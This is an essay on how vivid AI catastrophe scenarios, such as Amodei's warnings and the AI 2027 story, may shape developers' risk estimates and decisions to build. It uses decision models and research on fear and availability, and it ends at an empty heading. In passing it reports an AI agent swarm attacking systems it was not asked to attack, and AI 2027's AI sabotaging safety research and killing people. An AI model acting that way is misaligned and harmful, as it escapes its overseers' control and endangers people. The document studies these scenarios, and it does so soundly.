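# How vivid catastrophe scenarios shape AI developers' own risk tolerance

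## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Several people who founded or run the leading AI companies have said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. They are building it anyway, and some cite the danger as part of their reason. Their companies are *frontier developers*, which train the most capable AI models of their time. They have yet to build *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. *Superintelligence*, which would come after AGI, would be far more capable than any person. Many AI leaders and researchers think catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

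In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. He gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a more specific danger. A swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack, and he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that he had founded an AI company because he thought that, by building carefully and setting an example, Anthropic could lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

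Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is in the same position. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, quotes him on two ways AI progress "could go very badly". In the same month, Umoh wrote in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that both men fear the race they are trying to win.

The claim to test is that vivid accounts of catastrophe often lead builders to take on larger and riskier projects than they would otherwise have accepted, because they see those projects as protection. One would expect people who can picture a disaster in detail to take fewer chances with it. Amodei's case does not settle the matter, because Anthropic is slowing down while it continues to build. The essay that describes the swarm argues for slowing down, and Anthropic later put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei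 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

### The terms

A *vivid scenario* is a concrete, detailed story of how a catastrophe could happen. Amodei's botnet is one, with a culprit, a method, a date and a cost. His 25% is a bare *risk estimate*, meaning a person's belief about how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. *Framing Risk* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, also uses probability and magnitude. AI leaders tend to be vague about the magnitude. Elon Musk has put his figure for "doom" at around 20%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. But as Axios points out, some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, so these numbers may not describe the same event.

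*Risk attitude* is how a person trades possible losses against possible gains when the estimates stay fixed. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, separate it from the estimate with a short equation:

Preference(X) = a × Expected benefit(X) + b × Perceived risk(X) + c

Here X is an option, and perceived risk is the person's own estimate of its danger. The person's attitude to risk is b, which is negative if they dislike risk and positive if they are drawn to it. Two people with the same b will choose differently if they see different risks, so someone who knows only their choices cannot tell whether they differ in attitude or in perceived risk.

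Apparent differences in people's attitudes to risk are often differences in how much risk they see. In a 1997 study by Weber and Milliman, commuters chose between trains with uncertain arrival times. Their preferences changed when the choice involved saving time rather than losing it, but so did their judgement of which train was riskier. Once the researchers accounted for that judgement, most commuters' attitude to risk had stayed the same. The same was true of people trading in a simulated stock market during winning and losing runs. *Perceived Risk Attitudes*, the paper reporting these results, also cites earlier work which found that entrepreneurs were more optimistic about risks than other managers, but no fonder of taking them. AI founders are entrepreneurs too, but the people in those studies didn't think their ventures might end the world.

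*Risk tolerance* is the level of danger that a person or organisation accepts in practice. It depends on their estimates of the risk, their attitude to it, and the alternatives they think they have. Frontier developers seldom state theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because the company ruled out "severe harm" without defining it and the evaluators had to infer the tolerance from the levels of AI capability that the company treated as warning signs. Ordinary risk management separates estimating how likely and how severe a harm is from deciding whether to accept it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists these as two stages.

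A *protective system* is a technology that is meant to prevent or limit a feared catastrophe but may itself be dangerous. Carefully built AI is a protective system in Amodei's argument, because he expects it to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

The distinctions affect how to respond to a risky project. Better information could help a builder who has misjudged the danger, but it won't help one who likes danger. In that case, Weber and Milliman suggest working on the emotional response instead.

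### The builder's comparison

Suppose a builder cares only about keeping the chance of catastrophe as low as possible. Let q be the chance of catastrophe if the builder stays out, and p the chance if the builder enters. Both cover catastrophe from any source, whether the builder's own system or someone else's. The builder enters only when p is below q.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 5% and p is 10%. Entering would double the chance of catastrophe, so the builder stays out. Then a frightening, detailed story about reckless rivals raises the builder's q to 30%. Because rivals remain dangerous even with a careful competitor around, the story also raises p, but only to 15%. The builder now enters, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe after refusing a 10% one, even though its attitude to risk has not changed. This is *risk substitution*, which means avoiding one danger by taking on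 another.

By its own estimates, the builder chose well, since a 15% risk is better than a 30% risk. But if the story was wrong and the true chances were still 5% and 10%, the story doubled the danger by leading the builder to enter. Once the builder enters, nobody can observe q, because it is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened otherwise.

A frightening story does not always have this effect. It depends on whom the story is about:

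| What the builder has heard | q (stay out) | p (enter) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 5% | 10% | Stays out |
| A story about reckless rivals | 30% | 15% | Enters |
| A story about AI going wrong whoever builds it | 30% | 35% | Stays out |
| A story about the builder's own system failing | 5% | 25% | Stays out |

For the choice to flip, q has to rise enough more than p to close the original five-point gap between them. In the story about rivals, q rises by 25 points and p by only 5, so the choice flips. When both rise by 25, the builder is far more frightened than before but still stays out.

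One set of assumptions that would make q rise this much faster than p is that the builder's own system adds 9 percentage points of danger and its entry removes four fifths of the danger from rivals. Ignoring the small overlap between the two, p = 9% + 0.2q, so the builder enters once q passes 11.25%. That threshold depends heavily on the 0.2 multiplier. If entry removed only half of the rivals' danger, q would have to reach 18% first. If entry spurred rivals on enough to bring the multiplier to 1 or more, no scenario about rivals, however frightening, could make entry the safer choice.

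People disagree about this number, though they don't express it as a number. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the general point that one's own actions affect how likely an adversary is to race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, applies this to Anthropic. He thinks its pursuit of superintelligence induces others to pursue it too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but he replies that a leading company also pulls its competitors towards better safety practices, and he thinks the record supports this. Both effects could easily be real, and the comparison requires the difference between them.

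There is a similar question about the 9 points. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks developers' choices determine how large the risk is. Weber and colleagues describe a similar, older finding about managers, who distinguish sharply between gambling, where they can't control the odds, and risk-taking, where skill can improve them. A sense of control lowers the risk managers perceive, whether or not the control is real. A builder who only feels in control will use the same low p that real control would justify, and builders will find it hard to tell which situation they are in.

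So far the size of the catastrophe has not come into it. If the loss is L whether or not the builder enters, then pL is smaller than qL exactly when p is smaller than q, and a more horrifying ending changes nothing. Real builders want other things besides safety, such as cures for diseases or revenue. Call the value of those B, and the builder enters when

B > (p − q) × L

A more dreadful catastrophe, meaning a larger L, gives a builder more reason to stay out if it judges p to be above q, and more reason to go ahead if it judges p to be below q.

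All of this assumes that p and q refer to the same catastrophe, and in arguments about AI they often don't. Amodei writes that not building the technology may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. That is a serious harm, but a different one from an AI escaping human control. If a builder counts it in q, q can rise even though the builder has learned nothing new about how AI behaves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials might make a similar trade, tolerating a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

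One can also refuse to compare the developer's p with its rivals'. NIST advises that where catastrophic risks are present, development should stop safely until the developer can manage them. By that standard, a p of 15% is too high even if the rivals' is 30%.

### The option of stopping everyone

The builder in the example considers only whether to enter or stay out. Leaving out the option of trying to get everyone to stop can determine the answer.

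Suppose the builder works toward a general halt that has a chance t of succeeding. If the halt works, the chance of catastrophe falls to roughly zero. If it fails, the chance is q. The overall chance is then (1 − t) × q. With q at 30%, a halt with a 60% chance of success brings the chance of catastrophe down to 12%, below the 15% from entering. The two options are equal at t = 50%. A builder who leaves out the halt is in effect assuming that t is low, and may never have examined that assumption.

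Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing at standard safety levels carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. What matters most in the model is how bad each state thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If they think it would be not very bad and they are closely matched, they race. If they think it would be bad enough, pausing is in the self-interest of both. Between those extremes, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. So the fear that leads a lone developer to race can also end the race, provided that both sides feel it. The researchers acknowledge that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, although they think it is growing. By contrast, Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic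 Risk*, models a race that is already under way and in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter anybody.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone could accept either objection without the other, because "infeasible" means that t is low, while "undesirable" is mostly about B, the benefits that a pause would forgo. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He now favours a slower pace, a middle course that a simple choice between taking part and staying out does not include.

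### Three routes from fear to risky building

In the worked example, fear acts through a *changed estimate*. Evidence for this route would be a builder whose q rose more than p after hearing the story, who decided to build only afterwards, and who became no more willing to take risks in the rest of life. Evidence against it would be p and q rising by similar amounts, or a high q that first appeared when the company already existed and needed defending. The percentages that AI leaders give in interviews are little help because they are single numbers. Amodei's 25% is a forecast for a world with Anthropic in it, so it is at best a p, and the argument for founding the company also needs the corresponding q.

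Fear could instead produce a *changed attitude*, in which the estimates stay at 5% and 10% but the builder now goes ahead anyway. This cannot happen to a builder who only minimises catastrophe, because it requires weighing the danger against something else and coming to mind the danger less. Musk sounded a little like this in 2025 when he said, in remarks quoted by Axios, that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to AI possibly turning out badly and would at least like to be alive to see it. To show that a vivid scenario caused such a shift, researchers would have to measure perceived risks and benefits separately, as Weber and colleagues do, and find that b had changed. If the difference disappeared once they controlled for perceived risk, they could rule out a changed attitude. The results on commuters, investors and entrepreneurs make that the more likely finding, though they are far from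 proof for AI.

The remaining route is a *changed view of the alternatives*. Suppose p stays at 15% and q at 30%, but the story convinces the builder that rivals are unlikely to agree to a halt. If t drops from 60% to 10%, the danger from pursuing a halt rises from 12% to 27%, and entering becomes the best choice left. Evidence for this route would be people who worked for a halt, gave up on their rivals and then started to build, or builders who slowed down once rivals credibly offered to do the same. A builder who continued at full speed when a workable halt was available would be evidence against it. Umoh notes that the limits Amodei proposed in September depend on coordination across the industry rather than on Anthropic acting alone. That is equally consistent with a builder who sees no good option in acting alone and a company protecting its market position.

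Fear may also have little to do with the decision to build AI. Someone might want to build it for the money or the science and only later cite the risk of catastrophe as a respectable reason. When a senior Anthropic researcher said in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, many people took it for marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing, although Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that influential figures in AI had been saying similar things for years. Sincere fear doesn't prove that it drove the decision, either, since a frightened founder might have built the same thing anyway. The most useful evidence would be a letter or diary, dated before the decision, that shows what the person had planned to do until they heard the catastrophe scenario.

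## How a vivid scenario changes the probability people assign

In the invented example above, a frightening story raised a builder's estimate of the danger from 5% to 30%. Psychologists have measured this effect in real people since the 1970s. Their subjects were mostly students judging the likelihood of events such as elections and floods, so the experiments are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size among AI developers.

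### Ease of imagining

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and seldom calculate it from data. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this shortcut the *availability heuristic*. Someone guessing at the divorce rate, for example, might recall divorces among their acquaintances. When people have no examples to remember, they imagine some. To judge whether a politician will lose office, they think of ways the politician might lose support, and the more easily these occur to them, the more likely the loss seems. In experiments with 877 people, the shortcut generally tracked real frequencies, but it misled people when something other than frequency made examples easy to think of.

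Nobody can remember an AI takeover, so anyone judging its likelihood has to build the example. A vivid scenario does that work for them.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to change a forecast. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to picture either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who pictured Carter winning gave him a better chance than students who pictured Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, although the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. Earlier researchers had thought that such effects came from explaining the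 event, which forces people to think up causes. Carroll asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it, and this made no difference.

In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found the same effect for events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe when they later got the chance. The homeowners had imagined a benefit, though, so this result applies more closely to a founder who imagines saving the world than to one who imagines it ending.

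Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Psychologists asked people to imagine catching a disease and found that this could make catching it seem more likely if the disease was easy to picture, and less likely if it was hard to picture. An obscure, technical account of how AI might go wrong could therefore leave a reader less worried than before.

### Why detail convinces

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more likely, because the detail also has to come true, but people often judge the more detailed prediction to be more likely. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in 1983. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the probability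 that a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations would both happen. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together.

This is the *conjunction fallacy*, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The forecasters seem to have judged how likely the invasion was to lead to a break in relations, and to have forgotten that the invasion had to happen too. Students gave a 2.2% probability to a flood, from any cause and anywhere in North America, that would drown more than a thousand people, but 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. Adding a motive, as stories about AI takeover usually do, can have the same effect. People thought it more likely that a Mr P. had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee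 at all.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them could notice the contradiction. The reader of a scenario is in the same position.

Suppose a story has six steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. Every step is a good bet, but the probability of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%

Adding a seventh step at 80% would cut the story's probability from 26% to 21%, while probably making it more convincing. But if the six-step story ends in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is at least 26%, and it is higher if catastrophe could also happen in other ways. A sceptic who multiplies the steps together and presents the result as the total chance of catastrophe is also making a mistake, because the result leaves out those other ways.

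The same arithmetic applies to a plan for building AI safely. A plan with six steps, each 80% likely to work, has a 74% chance of failing. Yet the most likely single failure, at the first step, has a probability of only 20%. Tversky and Kahneman warned that thinking in scenarios makes a plan's success seem more likely than it is, because success is one chain of likely steps, while failure can happen in many individually unlikely ways. A builder who thinks this way could easily overestimate the danger in a well-told story about a rival and underestimate the danger in its own project. Both errors make building look safer than staying out.

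Splitting an event into cases also raises its judged probability. Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two are the same. Splitting the alternative into cases lowers the judged probability of the original event.

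Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take the longer list as a hint from the experimenter. They had people take the last digit of their own telephone number, which nobody could read as a hint, and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Unlike the conjunction fallacy, this effect does not depend on extra assumptions in the story. A developer may have heard five ways a careless rival could lose control of its AI, yet think of its own possible failure simply as "something going wrong". It is then comparing a list of specific failures with one general possibility.

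Simple changes to a question can reduce these errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 31% when the students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. It fell to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. They had less success with other methods, such as arguments and bets, on a problem about a single person's character. A forecast about AI is also about a single case, so there is no group of similar cases to count.

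### The case of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a widely read vivid scenario about AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over most coding at a leading American company in early 2027. China steals the company's model, which tightens the race. AI systems then speed up their own development until, within about a year, they far exceed people at all intellectual work. When the systems show signs of sabotaging safety research, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months and narrowly keep control.

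Readers can therefore draw more than one lesson from the story. A reader who remembers the theft will worry about rivals, while one who remembers the sabotage will worry about AI no matter who builds it. These worries would push a potential builder toward different decisions.

*AI 2027* does not claim that events will follow this path, and its writers called themselves "highly uncertain" when they published it. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that a vaguer account would be more likely to come true. For instance, they had to give the AI particular goals, and Lifland recalled that they thought the ones they chose were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. That detail alone limits the probability of the exact story to at most 20%, and the other details lower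 it further.

Lifland had a good argument for including unlikely events in a scenario. If a startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any one month doesn't include it, but the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 52%. A scenario made up only of the most likely events would therefore include too few startling ones.

The authors also wanted AI 2027 to affect readers emotionally. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and he gave much of the credit for its success to the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Carroll's results suggest that such writing could raise readers' probability estimates without giving them any new evidence. It also gets people to read the evidence, and the authors published separate forecasts with their reasoning alongside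 the story.

The table helps show whether the story changed its authors' own estimates. It gives each author's median date for AGI, the date by which he thought it had a 50% chance of arriving. They use a demanding definition of AGI, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
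| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

While they were writing the scenario, Lifland's forecast moved towards its date and Kokotajlo's moved away. Lifland attributed his shift partly to forecasting models and test results, and partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. After publication, both men pushed their dates back. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median for full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because the group had improved its model of how AI speeds up AI research. Coding agents then improved faster than the group expected, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates about a year and a half earlier. By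 August 2026, the group had moved them slightly earlier again and judged that real progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

People absorbed in a story would be unlikely to move their predicted dates both earlier and later as evidence came in. But these revisions concerned only timing, and a vivid scenario could still have given the people who made them fixed ideas about how AI would develop and what would go wrong.

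Readers seem to have treated 2027 as more certain than the authors did. Several newspapers implied that the authors had been confident about that year, but the AI Futures Project denies that they were. Lifland partly blamed the title for the attention to 2027. By publication, that year was already earlier than either man's median for AGI, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

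The authors also had trouble imagining some good outcomes. They tried to write an ending in which making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but could not make the politics seem realistic. Lifland regarded this as a useful finding. He may be right, since a path that several informed people cannot construct may be unlikely. But the availability heuristic would also make a long pause seem impossible because it is hard to imagine. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the group published in July 2026, grew out of an attempt to work out what international coordination should look like, and shows the US government acting as the group hoped it would. If imagining an event makes it seem more likely, then imagining an international agreement should make one seem more likely too.

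### When the probability stops mattering

A story might also leave someone's probability estimate unchanged but make them pay less attention to it. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) is named for the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Sunstein wrote it a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans had given up flying or bought gas masks.

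*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes two experiments. In one, people read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water and said how much they would pay to remove the risk. The amount did not change when the risk was ten times as high. In the other, people said how much they would want to be paid to accept a painful but harmless electric shock. They asked for no more when the shock was certain than when its chance was 1%.

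Some other evidence for probability neglect has held up badly. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) found that people preferred an emotionally flat prize to an exciting one when they were certain to get it, but preferred the exciting one when the chance of winning was low. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project, repeated the test and found a difference in the opposite direction of less than a tenth of a standard deviation (d = −0.08). In *A shocking experiment* (2007), participants chose between lotteries with real electric shocks. They distorted the probabilities about as much as people do when they stand to lose money, which suggests that pain alone does not make people ignore the odds.

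If builders do neglect probability, a 15% chance of catastrophe and a 30% chance may feel much the same to them, which would weaken the comparison that is supposed to justify building. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people who face a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of measures against it. A builder who did this would also overestimate how much danger its own protective system removes.

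### When a scenario corrects a mistake

If people judge by what they can picture, they will underestimate dangers they have not pictured, and a good scenario can correct this. In the flood experiment, a student who had forgotten that earthquakes can cause floods would have been right to raise their estimate after the reminder. The mistake was to rate a flood caused by an earthquake as more likely than a flood from any cause. Similarly, when someone's estimate of AI catastrophe rises after they hear it broken down into specific cases, the earlier estimate may have been too low.

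Detailed scenarios also sometimes turn out to be roughly right. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Four years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said the story could almost pass for a slightly garbled history of the period. This example deserves some caution because Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, had worked on the sequel, *AI 2027*, and because people remember successful predictions more readily than failed ones. Still, a reader who dismissed the 2021 story for its many details would have been worse prepared than one who took it seriously.

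Dramatic coverage may also not distort people's judgement as much as psychologists long believed. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978) reported that people overestimate how often some causes of death occur and underestimate others, and suggested that this was partly because some causes get disproportionate exposure and are easier to remember. The study became the standard evidence that people overestimate dramatic dangers because the news is full of them. Thorsten Pachur, a psychologist at the Technical University of Munich, later noticed that no statistical analysis supported that conclusion, and re-analysed the original data together with two newer studies (Becker, 2024). The news did over-report dramatic deaths, and people in the 1978 study did misjudge them. But in the newer studies, and in all three combined, whether a cause of death was dramatic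 did not predict whether people overestimated it. The number of deaths among people they knew influenced their estimates much more. Pachur does not deny that the media can affect how people see risks.

His result weakens the claim about the news more than it weakens the availability heuristic, because deaths among one's acquaintances are also examples that come easily to mind. The result may be less reassuring about AI, because nobody has comparable experience to check a story about an AI catastrophe against. Someone who reads about murders can compare the reports with what has happened to the people they know, almost none of whom have been murdered.

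### Experiments with readers

In 2025, Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of AI catastrophe narratives in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks. Participants were still more concerned about immediate harms, and the headlines did not reduce that concern. However, a headline is a much weaker stimulus than a detailed scenario, and people can become more concerned about a risk without thinking it more likely.

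In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos, written by a research institute that warns of extinction, an investor who wants faster development, and a group concerned with AI's present harms. They argue that such narratives make the future of AI look predetermined and so narrow the range of policies that seem possible. If they are right, a catastrophe story may mainly affect which alternatives people consider. But they did not study readers, so they cannot show that the manifestos changed anyone's mind.

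None of these studies tested AI developers. The closest subjects were the professional forecasters in Istanbul, who often used scenarios in their work and still rated the more detailed prediction as more likely. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he wrote his 2021 scenario, but we can't tell from that whether the story changed anyone's estimates there.

Researchers could directly test the effect of vivid scenarios by randomly assigning developers to read about a rival losing control of its AI, about their own company losing control, or about neither. They would then ask each developer to estimate the chance of catastrophe both if their company keeps building and if it stops.

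## Whether fear and dread make people more cautious

A vivid catastrophe scenario usually frightens people as well as raising their estimate of the danger. Most of the experimental evidence suggests that fear makes people more careful, which is a serious problem for the claim that such scenarios push AI developers into riskier projects.

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) pooled 136 results from 50 articles, with 9,544 participants. Some of the original researchers frightened participants with films, photographs or written stories, while others measured how anxious participants were in general. The researchers then observed how participants gambled, or asked them how likely and how unpleasant various misfortunes would be. More fear went with less risk taking, with an average correlation (r) of 0.22, which means that fear accounted for about 5% of the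 variation in risk taking.

The effect is modest but fairly consistent in direction. Only nine of the 136 results pointed towards more risk taking, and only four of those were statistically significant. In experiments on decisions, the average effect of fear was larger when people could win real money or another tangible reward (0.31) than when they could not (0.14).

Six of the results came from experiments in which people read a frightening scenario written by the experimenter, which is the closest the research comes to a vivid scenario about AI. These six averaged 0.32, compared with 0.11 when people imagined a frightening scenario themselves. With so few results, the gap could be chance, but nothing in them suggests that reading a frightening story makes people reckless.

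Individual results varied widely around the overall average, from −0.52 to 0.84, and Wake and colleagues could explain only a little of the spread. Patients with anxiety disorders showed a larger effect than other people. In experiments that deliberately frightened people, the simple average was only 0.15. Across 53 comparisons, larger differences in fear did not reliably go with larger differences in risk taking (r = 0.11, not distinguishable from zero). A terrifying scenario may therefore make people no more careful than a mildly worrying one.

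The fear in these studies also had nothing to do with the decision. Someone would watch a frightening film, for example, and then choose between bets. Psychologists call this *incidental* fear. A founder who fears AI while deciding whether to build it has *integral* fear, which concerns the choice itself. Wake and colleagues left integral fear out of their analysis but mention medical research on it. A woman offered breast cancer screening may fear the cancer, the pain of the examination, or not knowing whether she is ill. She may go or stay away, depending on how these fears combine. A founder's decision likewise depends greatly on whether they fear what a rival will build or what their own company will build.

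Participants in gambling experiments can also usually see which option is safe, as when they choose between a certain $10 and a 50% chance of $20. The builder in the earlier example had no safe option, because they expected a 15% chance of catastrophe if they entered and a 30% chance if they stayed out. If fear makes that builder pick whatever looks least dangerous, they will enter. The finding that frightened people avoid risk is therefore compatible with frightened people founding AI companies, if they believe staying out is riskier.

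### Choosing between losses

People tend to gamble more when choosing between losses than between gains, even if the sums are identical. Habib, Cassotti and colleagues (2015), in *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking in the gain frame*, tested how emotions change this tendency. They gave students an imaginary sum, such as €50, and offered a choice between a sure result and a gamble for the whole amount. They described the sure result either as keeping €20 or as losing €30, which are equivalent. Before each choice, some students saw a photograph of a frightened face and others an angry one. The table shows how often each group gambled.

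| Photograph | Sure option described as a gain | Sure option described as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 51% |
| Frightened face | 25% | 58% |
| Angry face | 50% | 58% |

Fear made the students more cautious only when the sure option sounded like a gain. When it sounded like a loss, the differences among the three groups could be due to chance. The experiment was small, with about 20 students in each group, and even the fall from 36% to 25% is significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. Habib and colleagues acknowledge that their result for losses contradicts Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). They point out that the earlier experiments concerned people's lasting tendency to feel fear or anger, whereas the photographs produced a passing mood.

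The pooled data are not enough to tell whether fear makes people more cautious when they are trying to avoid a loss. Wake and colleagues found 32 results for choices between gains, where fear's average effect on caution was 0.23, and only five for choices between losses, where it was −0.05. Those five results came from four groups of participants, and averaging by group instead gives 0.14. The difference between gains and losses was not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

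That gap matters because some people think catastrophe will happen unless somebody prevents it. Suppose a founder believes that if the company stays out, a rival's AI will certainly cost humanity half of everything it values, and that if the company enters, humanity is equally likely to lose everything or nothing. The expected loss is the same either way. A founder who thinks about the half that would survive will probably refuse the gamble to protect it, while one who thinks about the half that would be lost is more likely to take it.

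Whether people who believe in doom see the possible outcomes as losses or gains depends on what they compare them with. Someone who measures every future against the present world will see mostly losses, but someone already resigned to the end of the world might treat any survival as a gain and guard it carefully.

This would be a change in the founder's attitude toward risk, since the founder's estimates stay the same. But Weber and Milliman's results on commuters suggest that describing AI as a looming loss might change the estimates instead, by making the gamble look less dangerous.

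### Fear, anger and the sense of control

Lerner and Keltner's explanation of why fear makes people cautious also suggests when it might not. They argue that each emotion comes with assumptions about the world that affect the person's next judgements. *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making* (Han, Lerner and Keltner, 2007) says that a frightened person feels unsure about what is happening and feels that circumstances control it, while an angry person feels sure about what happened and holds individuals responsible. Uncertainty and lack of control make a danger seem larger, so fear and anger should have opposite effects on judgements of risk, even though both are unpleasant.

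In Lerner and Keltner's 2001 experiments, fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and chose safer options, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and chose riskier options. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The difference between fearful and angry people was partly due to how much control they felt they had.

A larger test followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They answered questions at home through their television sets that November (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, 2003). To induce fear or anger, the researchers used real news coverage of the attacks. They had run pilot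 tests to find clips that provoked mainly fear and others that provoked mainly anger, according to a first-hand account in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008).

Fear raised people's estimates of the risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the reverse. The pattern held both for emotions the researchers induced and for those people already felt. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of that gap. The emotion in this study concerned the danger people were judging, so the study is closer to a founder's situation than one in which people watch a frightening film and then place a bet.

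ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that angry people also supported tougher policies than frightened people, although they thought further attacks were less likely. This does not fit very well with the builder's comparison between the danger of entering (p) and the danger of staying out (q). If anger at a reckless rival lowers a builder's estimate of danger in general, p and q may both fall. An angry builder could still enter for another reason, such as wanting the rival to lose.

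Anger could still bias the comparison in favour of building. The researcher Baruch Fischhoff warned in Medical News Today (2005) that angry people may overestimate the chance that anti-terror programmes will succeed. A developer who made the same mistake would overestimate how much a protective system could reduce the danger from a rival.

Han and colleagues describe an experiment in which anxious people preferred a safe job with a low reward to a risky job with a high one, while sad people preferred the risky job. The proposed explanation is that anxiety makes people want to reduce uncertainty, whereas sadness, which comes from a sense of loss, makes them look for rewards. A story about the end of the world could easily leave a reader more sad than afraid.

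Fear might lead people to build AI if building it seems to restore control. Someone who cannot influence what other AI companies do may find it reassuring to run a company of their own. This is a guess that the experiments did not test, because none of them let frightened people reduce their fear by taking charge of the danger.

### Feeling threatened without feeling anxious

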